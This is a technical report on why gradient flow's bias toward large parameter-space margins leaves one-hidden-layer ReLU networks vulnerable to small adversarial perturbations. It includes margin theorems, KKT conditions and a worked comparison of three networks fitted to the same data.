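# How gradient flow's bias toward large margins produces adversarial examples in one-hidden-layer networks

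## What is the puzzle about trained networks and small input changes?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. The classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy, though the two look identical to a person.

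Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. To find one, they took an image x and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r while keeping all pixel values in the allowed range. Finding the exact smallest change is usually too hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. This worked for every network and image they tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly, and it labelled the altered copies "ostrich". The average change per pixel was about 0.0065, on an intensity scale from 0 to 1.

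Random noise does far less damage than small changes computed to fool a network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units that misclassified only 1.64% of new digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, computed separately for each image, reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. Changes computed for a network with layers of 200 units also fooled the 100-unit network on 20.3% of the images. Linear classifiers were vulnerable too, a point that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) repeated to counter the common view that the flaw is specific to deep networks.

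In the image collections tested so far, images from different classes are, with few exceptions, much further apart than the size of a typical attack, so a classifier need not draw its boundary close to them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label in four collections, where distance means the largest difference in any single pixel value. On MNIST, the smallest distance between training images with different labels was 0.737, while attacks in the literature typically change pixels by up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the smallest distance was 0.212 and the typical attack size was 0.031. Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual attack size in all four collections.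 *OCCAM* (2024) found that the classes in Tiny ImageNet are also separated.

A gap of that kind is enough for a robust classifier to exist, and Yang and colleagues' proof is short. Suppose that positive and negative inputs are always at least 2r apart, and let

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative input − distance from x to the nearest positive input) / 2r.

At a positive input the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. A step of length s changes each distance by at most s, and therefore changes f by at most s/r, so no step shorter than r can bring f down to zero. The same holds for negative inputs with the signs reversed. This argument only shows what is possible in principle. It needs the gap to hold for the whole distribution, while the measurements cover finite collections, and f is not a network produced by ordinary training. Still, it gives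 reason to suspect the way people build and train classifiers rather than the data.

Part of the problem may exist before training, since networks with random weights already have adversarial examples, as Daniely and Mehalel prove for convolutional networks. But training changes the weights, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that results about random networks may not hold for trained ones. They ask what training contributes in the simplest network where the question is interesting.

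### The network

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

N(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j).

The sum runs over the hidden neurons, and their number is the network's width. Papers also call this kind of network two-layer, depth-2 or shallow. Neuron j has a weight vector w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j. It computes w_j·x + b_j and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cut-off is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The predicted label is the sign of N(x), +1 or −1, and the decision boundary is the surface where the sign changes.

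The neuron's active region is the set of inputs for which w_j·x + b_j is positive. These are all the inputs on one side of a flat surface perpendicular to w_j. The bias shifts this surface without turning it. When b_j = 0, the surface passes through the origin. A negative bias moves it a distance of |b_j|/‖w_j‖ from the origin in the direction of w_j, so only inputs with a large enough component along w_j activate the neuron. The sign of v_j determines whether an active neuron raises or lowers the output.

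Active regions determine how a small change to an input x can affect the output. If x lies well inside the region of neuron j, adding a small vector Δ to x changes that neuron's contribution by v_j(w_j·Δ). If x lies well outside, the contribution stays at zero. A small change to an input inside or near the regions of many neurons can therefore alter all their contributions at once.

A network with one-dimensional inputs, which Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, is small enough to check by hand:

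N(x) = max(0, x/2 + 1/2) − max(0, −x/2 + 1/2).

The first neuron is active for x > −1 and has output weight +1. The second is active for x < 1 and has output weight −1. Both are active between −1 and 1, where their terms sum to N(x) = x. The output is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, and the decision boundary is the single point x = 0.

### Training, and what rescaling leaves alone

The training set consists of n inputs x_i with labels y_i, each +1 or −1. For one example, the product q = y·N(x) is positive when the network gets the label right, and it is larger the further the output lies on the correct side of zero. The exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). At q = 5 both are about 0.0067, but at q = −5 the exponential loss is about 148 and the logistic loss is about 5. Both losses keep falling towards zero as q grows and never reach it, so increasing q always lowers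 the loss, even on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

Write θ for the list of all the parameters (every w_j, b_j and v_j) and L(θ) for the average loss over the training set. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, replacing θ by θ − η∇L(θ). Gradient flow is the limit of infinitesimally small steps, in which θ moves along a smooth path given by

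dθ/dt = −∇L(θ(t)).

Nobody trains a network with gradient flow, but its path is easier to analyse. ReLU has no derivative at its kink at zero, so the proofs allow any slope between 0 and 1 there.

Networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many settings of θ fit the training set perfectly, but only some of them do well on new data. An explicit penalty, for instance on large parameters, could influence which one training finds. Yet networks tend to do well on new data even without a penalty, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the work on why. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to find some of the fitting solutions rather than others, even though the loss doesn't favor them. Most of the work on it treats the bias as a benefit.

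There is one more property of the network that the later arguments rely on throughout. Multiply every parameter by the same number α > 0. Because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z), the value of each neuron grows by a factor of α; the output weight supplies a second factor, and so

N(x) becomes α²·N(x).

A network is homogeneous if multiplying its parameters θ by any α > 0 multiplies its output by α^L for some fixed L. Here L = 2. Since α² is positive, this scaling doesn't change the sign of the output for any x, so every predicted label stays the same. The decision boundary therefore depends only on the direction of θ.

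Because of this property, if a network already classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its parameters makes each q four times as large and lowers the loss without changing the classifier. So a low loss alone doesn't show how far the inputs are from the boundary. Vardi notes that a ReLU network has this property only if it has no skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and no bias terms beyond the first hidden layer. Many practical networks don't meet these conditions.

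### Boundary distance and its scale

The boundary distance of an input is the length of the smallest change that alters its predicted label. Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and not the largest change to one pixel that Yang and colleagues used. For a correctly classified training set, Smorodinsky and colleagues take the worst case over all the examples,

γ(θ) = min over i of inf { ‖Δ‖ : sign N(x_i + Δ) ≠ y_i },

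and call it the robustness margin. In their two-neuron network, with training points at −1 and 1, both points have boundary distance 1. No classifier can do better there, because the two points are only 2 apart.

With many dimensions one has to decide what counts as small. Vardi and colleagues consider inputs of norm √d, which is what d coordinates of size about 1 give: the squares add up to about d. For two such inputs

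‖x − x'‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x'‖² − 2x·x' = 2d − 2x·x'.

If x and x' have norm √d and point in independent random directions, their inner product x·x' is with high probability no larger than about √d·log d. This is small compared with d when d is large, so the inputs lie roughly √(2d) apart. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and random vectors with that many coordinates and norm √784 = 28 are typically about 40 apart.

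Two inputs of norm √d are at most 2√d apart. If a network assigns each label to at least one such input, a change of length at most 2√d can therefore turn any input into one with the other label. This means the distance from an input to the decision boundary can be at most of order √d. A network is √d-robust if it achieves this order, meaning that no change of size o(√d) flips a label. A size is o(√d) if its ratio to √d tends to zero as d grows, which is true of d^(1/4) but not of √d/8. Because √d-robustness describes how networks behave as the dimension increases, measuring one network of fixed size cannot show whether it holds.

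Vardi and colleagues apply the definition to training inputs. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) instead require it to hold for a new input with probability tending to 1.

A change that fools a fragile network can be very small in each coordinate. For example, a change of length 1 spread evenly over 784 coordinates moves each one by 1/28, or about 0.036, while the coordinates themselves have size about 1. A change of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates (so √d = 28 here), would move each one by 1 if spread evenly, and could erase the picture.

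Some papers scale the inputs to norm 1 instead, which divides every length by √d, including the spread of the noise around a cluster's centre. Min and Vidal (2024) use this scale in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, with K clusters whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. They compare a classifier that fails at a radius of about 1/√K with another that is robust to perturbations of up to about √2/2. For inputs of norm √d, these radii become about √(d/K) and √(d/2), so only the second classifier is √d-robust when K grows with d.

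| Quantity | Inputs of norm √d | Inputs of norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two orthogonal inputs | √(2d) | √2 |
| Best possible order of boundary distance | √d | constant |
| Critical radius of Min and Vidal's fragile classifier | √(d/K) | 1/√K |

### The question

Frei and colleagues explain why the role of training cannot be studied on arbitrary data. If inputs with opposite labels lie close together, no robust classifier exists, so the training method is not at fault for failing to find one. The test case must be data with a wide gap between classes, for which a robust network of the same form as the trained one can be constructed. Vardi and colleagues construct such a network for training points whose inner products are at most a fixed fraction of d. Frei and colleagues construct one for clustered data, where flipping the network's label for a new input requires, with high probability,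 changing the input by more than √d/8.

The question is then whether gradient flow selects fragile one-hidden-layer ReLU networks even though robust ones also fit such data.

Once the loss is small enough, gradient flow with the logistic or exponential loss converges in direction to a network that is not √d-robust, whatever its width, if the training data meet three conditions. The training points, or the centres of the clusters they come from, must be nearly orthogonal. Each label must have a fair share of them, and their number must grow with d but stay below a limit set by their inner products. The network is not robust because gradient flow favours a large margin relative to the size of the parameters, which can reduce the distance between inputs and the decision boundary.

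## Which margin does gradient flow maximise, and why?

The simplest case is a linear classifier, N(x) = w·x, which has a weight vector w and no hidden neurons. Its decision boundary is the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to w. Suppose the training set is linearly separable, meaning that some vector w* gives y_i(w*·x_i) > 0 for every training example. Many other vectors then separate the classes too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with small enough steps turns w towards the same separating direction wherever it starts.

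### Linear classifiers

Write q_i = y_i(w·x_i), and let S be the exponential loss summed over the training set. Gradient descent moves w in the direction

−∇S(w) = Σ_i e^(−q_i) y_i x_i.

The inner product of this vector with w* is a sum of positive terms, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. Yet gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss brings the gradient to zero in the limit. Both can be true only if every q_i goes to infinity, which means the length of w must also go to infinity.

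As w grows, fewer examples influence its direction. Suppose two examples have q = 1 and q = 2 when w has length 1. When w has length 10 and the same direction, they have q = 10 and q = 20, and their weights in the sum are e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the first counts about 22,000 times as much as the second. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest q, called the support vectors, contribute. Because w grows without limit, their contributions eventually far outweigh the starting point. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of the vectors y_i x_i over the support vectors, with non-negative coefficients.

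That is enough to identify it. Scale the limiting vector so that its smallest q_i is 1, and call the result ŵ. Then

ŵ = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, with α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 unless q_i = 1.

These are the optimality conditions for a well-known problem, the hard-margin support vector machine:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

The problem is convex, so it has no local optima apart from the global one, and a vector that meets the conditions solves it. Soudry and colleagues turn this sketch into a proof that

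w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. One can see where the logarithm comes from. At w = ŵ log t each support vector has weight e^(−log t) = 1/t, and from one step to the next log t also increases by about 1/t.

The distance from x_i to the boundary is |w·x_i|/‖w‖. The smallest value of y_i(w·x_i)/‖w‖ is therefore both a margin relative to the size of the parameters and the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary. Since ŵ maximises this value, no linear classifier through the origin is more robust to changes in the training inputs than ŵ.

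Adding an intercept b already breaks this agreement. As Soudry and colleagues point out, gradient descent on w·x + b minimises ‖w‖² + b² under the constraints, while the boundary distance depends on ‖w‖ alone. Take a positive example at (2, 0) and a negative one at (0, 1). The line farthest from both is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, which leaves each at distance √5/2 ≈ 1.118. Minimising ‖w‖² + b² instead gives w = (2/3, −2/3) and b = −1/3, which leaves each at distance 1/‖w‖ ≈ 1.061. This distance is only 5% smaller, but a one-hidden-layer network has a bias in every neuron, and each one adds to the parameter norm in the same way.

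### The margin of a network

Since rescaling θ by α multiplies the output by α², a fair comparison between networks has to divide by the squared norm. The parameter-space margin is

M(θ) = min over i of y_i N(x_i) / ‖θ‖²,

which depends only on the direction of θ. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call it the normalised margin.

M(θ) gives a lower bound on the distance from a correctly classified training example to the decision boundary, though it is not itself a distance. Moving the input by a distance s changes N by at most s·Σ_j |v_j|‖w_j‖, which is at most s‖θ‖²/2 because 2|v_j|‖w_j‖ ≤ v_j² + ‖w_j‖². Every training example that the network classifies correctly is therefore at least 2M(θ) from the boundary. Lyu and Li inferred from a bound of this kind that longer training might make networks more robust, and in their experiments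 boundary distances did increase, on both training and test images. But raising the lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the distance itself, because the true distance may already be far above the bound.

### The theorem and its threshold

Lyu and Li, together with Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, established the result on which the rest of the theory depends. Take a homogeneous ReLU network and run gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss. If the loss falls below a certain threshold at some time, it goes on to zero, the norm of θ goes to infinity, and θ/‖θ‖ converges to the direction of a KKT point of the problem

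minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point is a parameter vector that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. Minimising the norm here is equivalent to maximising M. If we scale θ until its smallest y_i N(x_i) is 1, it just meets the constraints and its squared norm is 1/M(θ). The direction with the largest margin therefore meets them with the smallest norm.

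The threshold is the loss of a single example with q = 0, where q = y·N(x) as before. If the loss summed over all examples is below this threshold, every example has q > 0, so the network classifies the whole training set correctly. The threshold's value depends on how one writes the loss.

| Loss on one example | Threshold for the sum | Threshold for the average over n examples |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−q) | 1 | 1/n |
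| ln(1 + e^(−q)), natural logarithm | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | (ln 2)/n |
| log₂(1 + e^(−q)) | 1 | 1/n |

Papers state the loss threshold for correct classification differently, and one states it incorrectly. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, sum the loss over the training examples. Frei and colleagues average it and use base-2 logarithms, which makes the threshold 1/n for both the exponential and logistic losses. Smorodinsky and colleagues also give 1/n for both, but they write the logistic loss with the natural logarithm, for which 1/n is too high. For example, with a single training example, a natural-log loss of 0.9 is below 1, but q is about −0.38 and the label is wrong. The correct threshold for that loss is (ln 2)/n. Their own results concern the exponential loss, for which 1/n is correct.

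Getting below the threshold takes more than classifying every example correctly. A thousand examples with q = 1 are all classified correctly, but their exponential losses add up to about 368. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient flow gets below the threshold. For that, Lyu and Li refer to separate work showing that gradient descent can fit the training data if the network is wide enough.

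### Why the margin does not decrease

M(θ) itself can fall for a short time during training. Lyu and Li therefore follow a smoothed version that replaces the smallest q_i with log(1/S), where S = Σ_i e^(−q_i) is again the summed exponential loss:

M̃(θ) = log(1/S) / ‖θ‖².

S is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so log(1/S) lies between q_min − log n and q_min. M̃ therefore lies between M − (log n)/‖θ‖² and M, and the gap between M̃ and M vanishes as ‖θ‖ grows.

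The proof that M̃ does not decrease takes only a few lines if one ignores the points where ReLU has no derivative. Differentiating q_i(cθ) = c²q_i(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇q_i = 2q_i. Along gradient flow dθ/dt = Σ_i e^(−q_i)∇q_i, and so

θ·dθ/dt = 2 Σ_i e^(−q_i) q_i ≥ 2S log(1/S),

because every q_i is at least q_min, which is at least log(1/S). The right-hand side is positive once S < 1, so from then on the parameters only get longer.

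The loss falls at the rate −dS/dt = ‖dθ/dt‖². The velocity dθ/dt has one component along θ, which lengthens it, and another at right angles, which turns it. Dropping the turning component gives

−dS/dt ≥ (θ·dθ/dt)² / ‖θ‖².

Dividing both sides by S log(1/S) turns the left side into the rate of change of log log(1/S). By the previous inequality, the right side is at least 2(θ·dθ/dt)/‖θ‖², which is the rate of change of log ‖θ‖². So log(1/S) grows, in relative terms, at least as fast as ‖θ‖², and their ratio, the smoothed margin M̃, cannot fall. The argument dropped the turning component, which makes M̃ strictly increase whenever θ changes direction.

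This also explains why the limit is a KKT point. Turning θ raises M̃, which cannot exceed the largest margin that any direction achieves, so the total amount of turning is limited. Since log ‖θ‖ grows without bound, there must be moments when θ grows while hardly turning. At such a moment θ is almost parallel to its velocity, the sum of the vectors ∇q_i with weights e^(−q_i). Only the examples with the smallest q have appreciable weight in that sum, as for linear classifiers, and these weights, suitably rescaled, become the multipliers in the KKT conditions.

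Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is a KKT direction, but not that the direction converges. It can fail to converge even for a smooth homogeneous function, and they constructed one for which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for networks built from ReLU and other common layers, because these networks compute functions from a class that excludes endless oscillation, and within this class the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length.

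### The KKT conditions, neuron by neuron

A parameter vector θ is a KKT point of the margin problem if there are numbers λ_1, …, λ_n, called multipliers, such that

- y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i;
- λ_i ≥ 0 for every i;
- λ_i = 0 unless y_i N(x_i) = 1;
- θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ N(x_i).

Examples with y_i N(x_i) = 1 are the margin examples, the counterpart of the support vectors. The third condition removes all other examples from the sum in the fourth.

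For a one-hidden-layer network the fourth condition becomes concrete. Write σ'_ij for the slope of the ReLU in neuron j at input x_i. It is 1 if w_j·x_i + b_j is positive and 0 if it is negative. At the kink, where w_j·x_i + b_j = 0, it may be any number in [0, 1]. The derivative of N(x_i) is v_j σ'_ij x_i with respect to w_j, and v_j σ'_ij with respect to b_j. Substituting these gives the formulas that Vardi and colleagues use throughout their proof:

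w_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i v_j σ'_ij x_i,

b_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i v_j σ'_ij.

Each neuron's weight vector is thus a weighted sum of the margin examples on which the neuron is active, and examples at its kink may contribute partially. The sum adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones if the neuron's output weight is positive, and does the reverse if it is negative. The bias is the same sum with the number 1 in place of each x_i. All neurons share the multipliers λ_i, so neurons with output weights of the same sign point the same way if they are active on the same margin examples and have the same values at their kinks.

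The derivative with respect to v_j supplies a third equation, v_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i max(0, w_j·x_i + b_j). Taking the inner product of the first formula with w_j and adding b_j times the second turns the right-hand side into v_j², so that

‖w_j‖² + b_j² = v_j².

At a KKT point, then, the two layers share the norm equally within every neuron.

The two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues offers a check:

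N(x) = max(0, x/2 + 1/2) − max(0, −x/2 + 1/2).

They train only the hidden layer and keep the output weights at +1 and −1, which leaves the formulas for w_j and b_j unchanged. The positive example is x = 1 and the negative one is x = −1, and both are margin examples. The first neuron is active at x = 1 and has its kink at x = −1. Setting σ' = 0 at the kink and λ = 1/2 for the example at x = 1 gives w_1 = 1/2 and b_1 = 1/2, as required. For the second neuron the two examples swap roles, and λ = 1/2 for the example at x = −1 gives w_2 = −1/2 and b_2 = 1/2. If the formulas required σ' = 1 at the kink, this network would not be a KKT point.

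### A KKT point need not have the largest margin

For linear classifiers the KKT conditions are sufficient for an optimum. For ReLU networks the constraints y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 are not convex in θ, and the conditions are only necessary. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two neurons, no biases and two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. Suppose that at the start the first neuron has a positive output weight and is active on both inputs, while the second is active on neither. The second neuron then has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, and it never moves. As the first neuron grows without limit, the second becomes negligible in comparison. Gradient flow converges in direction to

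w_1 = (0, 2), v_1 = 2, w_2 = (0, 0), v_2 = 0,

which meets all the KKT conditions and has ‖θ‖² = 8.

Giving each input its own neuron, pointing in that input's direction, meets the same constraints with ‖θ‖² ≈ 3.9 and so has about twice the margin. The limit is not locally optimal either. Changing w_1 to (δ, 2 − 4δ) for a small δ > 0 keeps the output at (1, 1/4) equal to 1 and lowers the squared norm by about 16δ. The output at (−1, 1/4) drops by 4δ, but a small second neuron pointing at this input can restore it and adds only about 7.8δ to the squared norm. Gradient flow does not make this improvement because the second neuron is inactive on both inputs.

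The starting condition for this failure holds with constant probability under standard random initialisation, and the result still holds if the inputs shift slightly. As the angle between the two inputs approaches 180 degrees, the norm at the KKT point can become arbitrarily many times larger than at the optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro also found a four-neuron network in which every neuron has non-zero weights and the KKT point is still not a local optimum. They prove that a KKT point of a one-hidden-layer network without biases is a local optimum if no training example lies at the kink of any neuron, though it may not be a global one. Fully connected networks without ReLU, whose layers only multiply by matrices, always reach the global optimum, whatever their depth.

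A proof about the network with the largest margin may therefore not apply to the network that gradient flow finds. For this reason, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, and later Frei and colleagues, prove that every KKT point is fragile on the data they study.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed a stronger result for one-hidden-layer networks of infinite width, where gradient flow maximises the margin globally. Frei and colleagues note that this margin is relative to the variation norm of the function the network computes. The variation norm is roughly the smallest total of |v_j| times the length of (w_j, b_j) over all ways of building the function from neurons. At a KKT point that total equals ½‖θ‖², because the layers share the norm equally, so this is the same margin problem without a limit on the number of neurons. In the example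 above, a wide network would have had other neurons already active on one input and not the other.

Chizat and Bach assume that the parameters and the gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem covers only finite networks, so it doesn't clearly justify this assumption. Ji and Telgarsky also have a finite-width version of Chizat and Bach's result for neurons that square the ReLU output. If, at some time, every possible direction is within ε of a neuron of each sign, and every neuron is within ε of its final direction, then the limiting margin is at most 4ε below the global maximum. But the number of neurons needed to cover all directions this closely grows exponentially with the input dimension, and the adversarial examples in this report occur in high dimensions.

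### Finite steps and other networks

The theorem covers gradient flow, and extending it to gradient descent is difficult. Lyu and Li prove the same conclusions for finite steps only when the output is a twice-differentiable function of the parameters, which rules out ReLU. Their proof relies on a guarantee that each step lowers the loss by an amount tied to the size of the gradient, and no such guarantee was known for functions with kinks. For the two-neuron ReLU network above, Smorodinsky and colleagues show that gradient descent with small steps converges to the same direction as the flow if it starts below the threshold.

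Other work relaxes the homogeneity assumption. Frei and colleagues mention an extension by Kunin and colleagues to quasi-homogeneous networks, in which different parameters may scale at different rates. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) goes further. It proves that, under gradient descent on the exponential loss, the normalised margin rises almost monotonically and the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem. The proof requires the network to be close to homogeneous in a precise sense and to separate the training data strongly enough. These conditions allow residual connections.

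The Euclidean norm in the margin problem comes from gradient descent, and other training methods can favour other margins. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states the problem for a general norm so that it covers Adam and Muon, two widely used alternatives.

Experiments suggest that the behaviour extends beyond what the proofs cover. Ji and Telgarsky trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They used a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous, and DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections and is not homogeneous. In both, the normalised margins of the individual training images levelled off as the loss went to zero. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with and without biases, and in both cases the normalised margin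 kept rising after the network had fitted every training image. It rose slowly, reaching only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, compared with about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

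## How can a larger margin leave inputs closer to the boundary?

The distance from an input to the decision boundary depends on how steeply the output falls as the input moves. The parameter-space margin instead divides the output by the squared length of the parameter vector, and a network with a short parameter vector can still have a steep output. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that fit the same training set. The one with the larger margin is much easier to fool. With 100 input coordinates, the calculation can be done by hand, and a third network with an even larger margin makes the cause easier to see.

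### Three networks that fit the same data

In an example with d = 100, the 100 training inputs are x_i = 10·e_i, where e_i has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Each input has norm 10 = √d, and any two are orthogonal. The first 50 have label +1 and the other 50 have label −1. Inputs with opposite labels are 10√2 ≈ 14.14 apart, so no classifier can keep every training input more than half that distance, about 7.07, from the boundary.

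Network A has one neuron for each example, with w_j = 2x_j/d, b_j = −1 and v_j = y_j. Each neuron's pre-activation is 0.2·10 − 1 = 1 at its own example and −1 at every other example, so exactly one neuron is active at each training input.

Network B also has one neuron for each example and the same output weights, but w_j = x_j/d and there is no bias. Each neuron again computes 1 at its own example, but it computes exactly 0 at every other example, so those inputs lie on the edge of its active region.

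Network C has only two neurons, with output weights +1 and −1 and no biases:

w_+ = (1/d) Σ_+ x_i and w_− = (1/d) Σ_− x_i,

where the sums run over the positive and the negative examples. Thus w_+ has 0.1 in each of the first 50 coordinates and 0 in the rest, and w_− has the reverse. Each neuron points in a class-average direction, the direction of the sum of all training inputs of one class.

All three networks give y_i N(x_i) = 1 on every example, so their margins differ only through their norms. Multiplying w_j and b_j by a positive number and dividing v_j by it changes the norm but not the function, so a fair comparison first gives the two layers of each neuron equal norm, as at a KKT point. That makes the norm as small as possible, and the neuron then adds

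2|v_j|·√(‖w_j‖² + b_j²)

to ‖θ‖². For A this is 2√(0.04 + 1) ≈ 2.04 per neuron, or about 204 in total. For B it is 0.2 per neuron, or 20 in total. In C each weight vector has length 0.1·√50 ≈ 0.707, so the two neurons together give 2.83. The margin M(θ) is 1/‖θ‖², so C's margin is about 7 times B's and 72 times A's.

No network without biases has a larger margin than C on these data, however wide it is. The outputs on the 50 positive examples must add up to at least 50. A neuron with a positive output weight can contribute at most v_j‖w_j‖·10√50, because the sum of the 50 inputs has length 10√50, and neurons with negative output weights can only lower the total. So v_j‖w_j‖ must sum to at least 50/(10√50) ≈ 0.707 over the positive neurons. The same bound holds for the negative neurons, so ‖θ‖² ≥ 2.83.

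### How far each input is from the boundary

In network A, lowering the first coordinate of the positive input 10·e_1 from 10 to 5 switches off the only active neuron and brings the output to 0. The output becomes negative only if a negative neuron switches on, which requires one of the last 50 coordinates to exceed 5. The shortest change that switches off the positive neuron and switches on a negative one has length √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07, which is the best any classifier can achieve here. At distances between 5 and 7.07, there is a region where no neuron is active and the output is exactly 0. Vardi and colleagues count an output of 0 as positive, so under their convention a change of length 5 is enough to flip the label of a negative input.

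In network B, lowering the first coordinate reduces the output by 0.1 per unit. Raising any of the last 50 coordinates from 0 switches on a negative neuron, which also reduces the output by 0.1 per unit. The steepest direction moves all 51 coordinates equally and has slope 0.1·√51 ≈ 0.714. The output therefore falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/0.714 ≈ 1.40, with each coordinate changing by only 0.196.

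In network C, the other 49 positive coordinates also matter because w_+ sums the first 50. Lowering the first 50 coordinates and raising the last 50 gives a slope of 0.1·√100 = 1 and a boundary distance of 1, and each coordinate changes by only 0.1.

| Network | Neurons | ‖θ‖² | Margin M(θ) | Steepest slope at a training input | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 203.96 | 0.0049 | 0.2 | 7.07 (output 0 from 5) |
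| B | 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.714 | 1.40 |
| C | 2 | 2.83 | 0.354 | 1 | 1.00 |

C has the largest margin of any bias-free network, but its ReLUs make it no more robust than a linear classifier. The hard-margin support vector machine for these data has weight 0.1 on the first 50 coordinates and −0.1 on the rest, and its boundary is also at distance 1 from every training input.

The gap widens with the dimension. For d inputs √d·e_i with evenly split labels, the same calculation gives boundary distances of √(d/2) for A, √(2d/(d + 2)) for B and 1 for C. At d = 10,000 these distances are about 70.7, 1.41 and 1, so only A is √d-robust.

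### Why a small norm can go with a steep output

The norm limits the slope of the output to at most ½‖θ‖², which is calculated as if every neuron were active at the same input and pushed the output in the same direction. For C, the limit is 1.41, close to the actual slope of 1. For A, the limit is 102, but the actual slope at a training input is 0.2 because 99 of the 100 neurons are inactive there. Moving from A to C therefore lowers the limit by a factor of 72 but raises the actual slope by a factor of 5.

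Negative biases keep A's other neurons inactive and account for most of its norm. If the norm excluded the biases, A would have ‖θ‖² = 40 instead of 204. That would still be twice B's value, because A's neurons have to rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 5, while B's have a distance of 10. For networks with one-dimensional inputs, *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves that including biases in the norm makes the smallest-norm fit unique and favours functions with few kinks.

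The step from B to C reduces the norm in another way. Fifty vectors of length 0.1 have a total length of 5, but if they are orthogonal, their sum has a length of only 0.1·√50 ≈ 0.707. A single neuron that responds to all 50 examples therefore needs much less norm than 50 neurons that respond to one each. But that neuron is sensitive to all 50 directions at every input. At 10·e_1, lowering the second coordinate reduces C's output, even though that coordinate is zero in the input and belongs to a different example. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that this kind of averaging is a key factor in the non-robustness of deep networks.

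In this example, though, most of the drop in boundary distance comes from removing the negative biases, which reduces the distance from 7.07 to 1.40. Sharing neurons then reduces it to 1.

Lyu and Li found a milder mismatch between margin and distance to the boundary in one of their MNIST networks. Its normalised margin more than doubled between 935 and 10,000 passes through the data, but for some attack sizes above 0.3, the share of training images that resisted the attack rose little or not at all. They suggested the slope of the output near the images may also change during training. In the three networks above, the slope grows fast enough to reverse the effect of the margin.

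### One change that flips every positive input

Vardi and colleagues apply a single perturbation to network B:

z = (4/d) Σ_− x_j.

With d = 100, z has 0.4 in each of the last 50 coordinates and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is 0.4·√50 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83. When z is added to any positive input, the input's own neuron still contributes 1, but each of the 50 negative neurons now contributes −0.1·0.4 = −0.04. The negative neurons together contribute −2, so the output goes from 1 to −1. Adding half of z brings the output to 0.

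The same z flips all 50 positive inputs, and the corresponding sum over the positive examples flips all 50 negative ones. In network C, z also changes the output from 1 to −1. In network A, z has no effect because a coordinate of 0.4 is far below the 5 required to activate a neuron. A perturbation in the direction of z would have to be longer than 35 to affect A's output.

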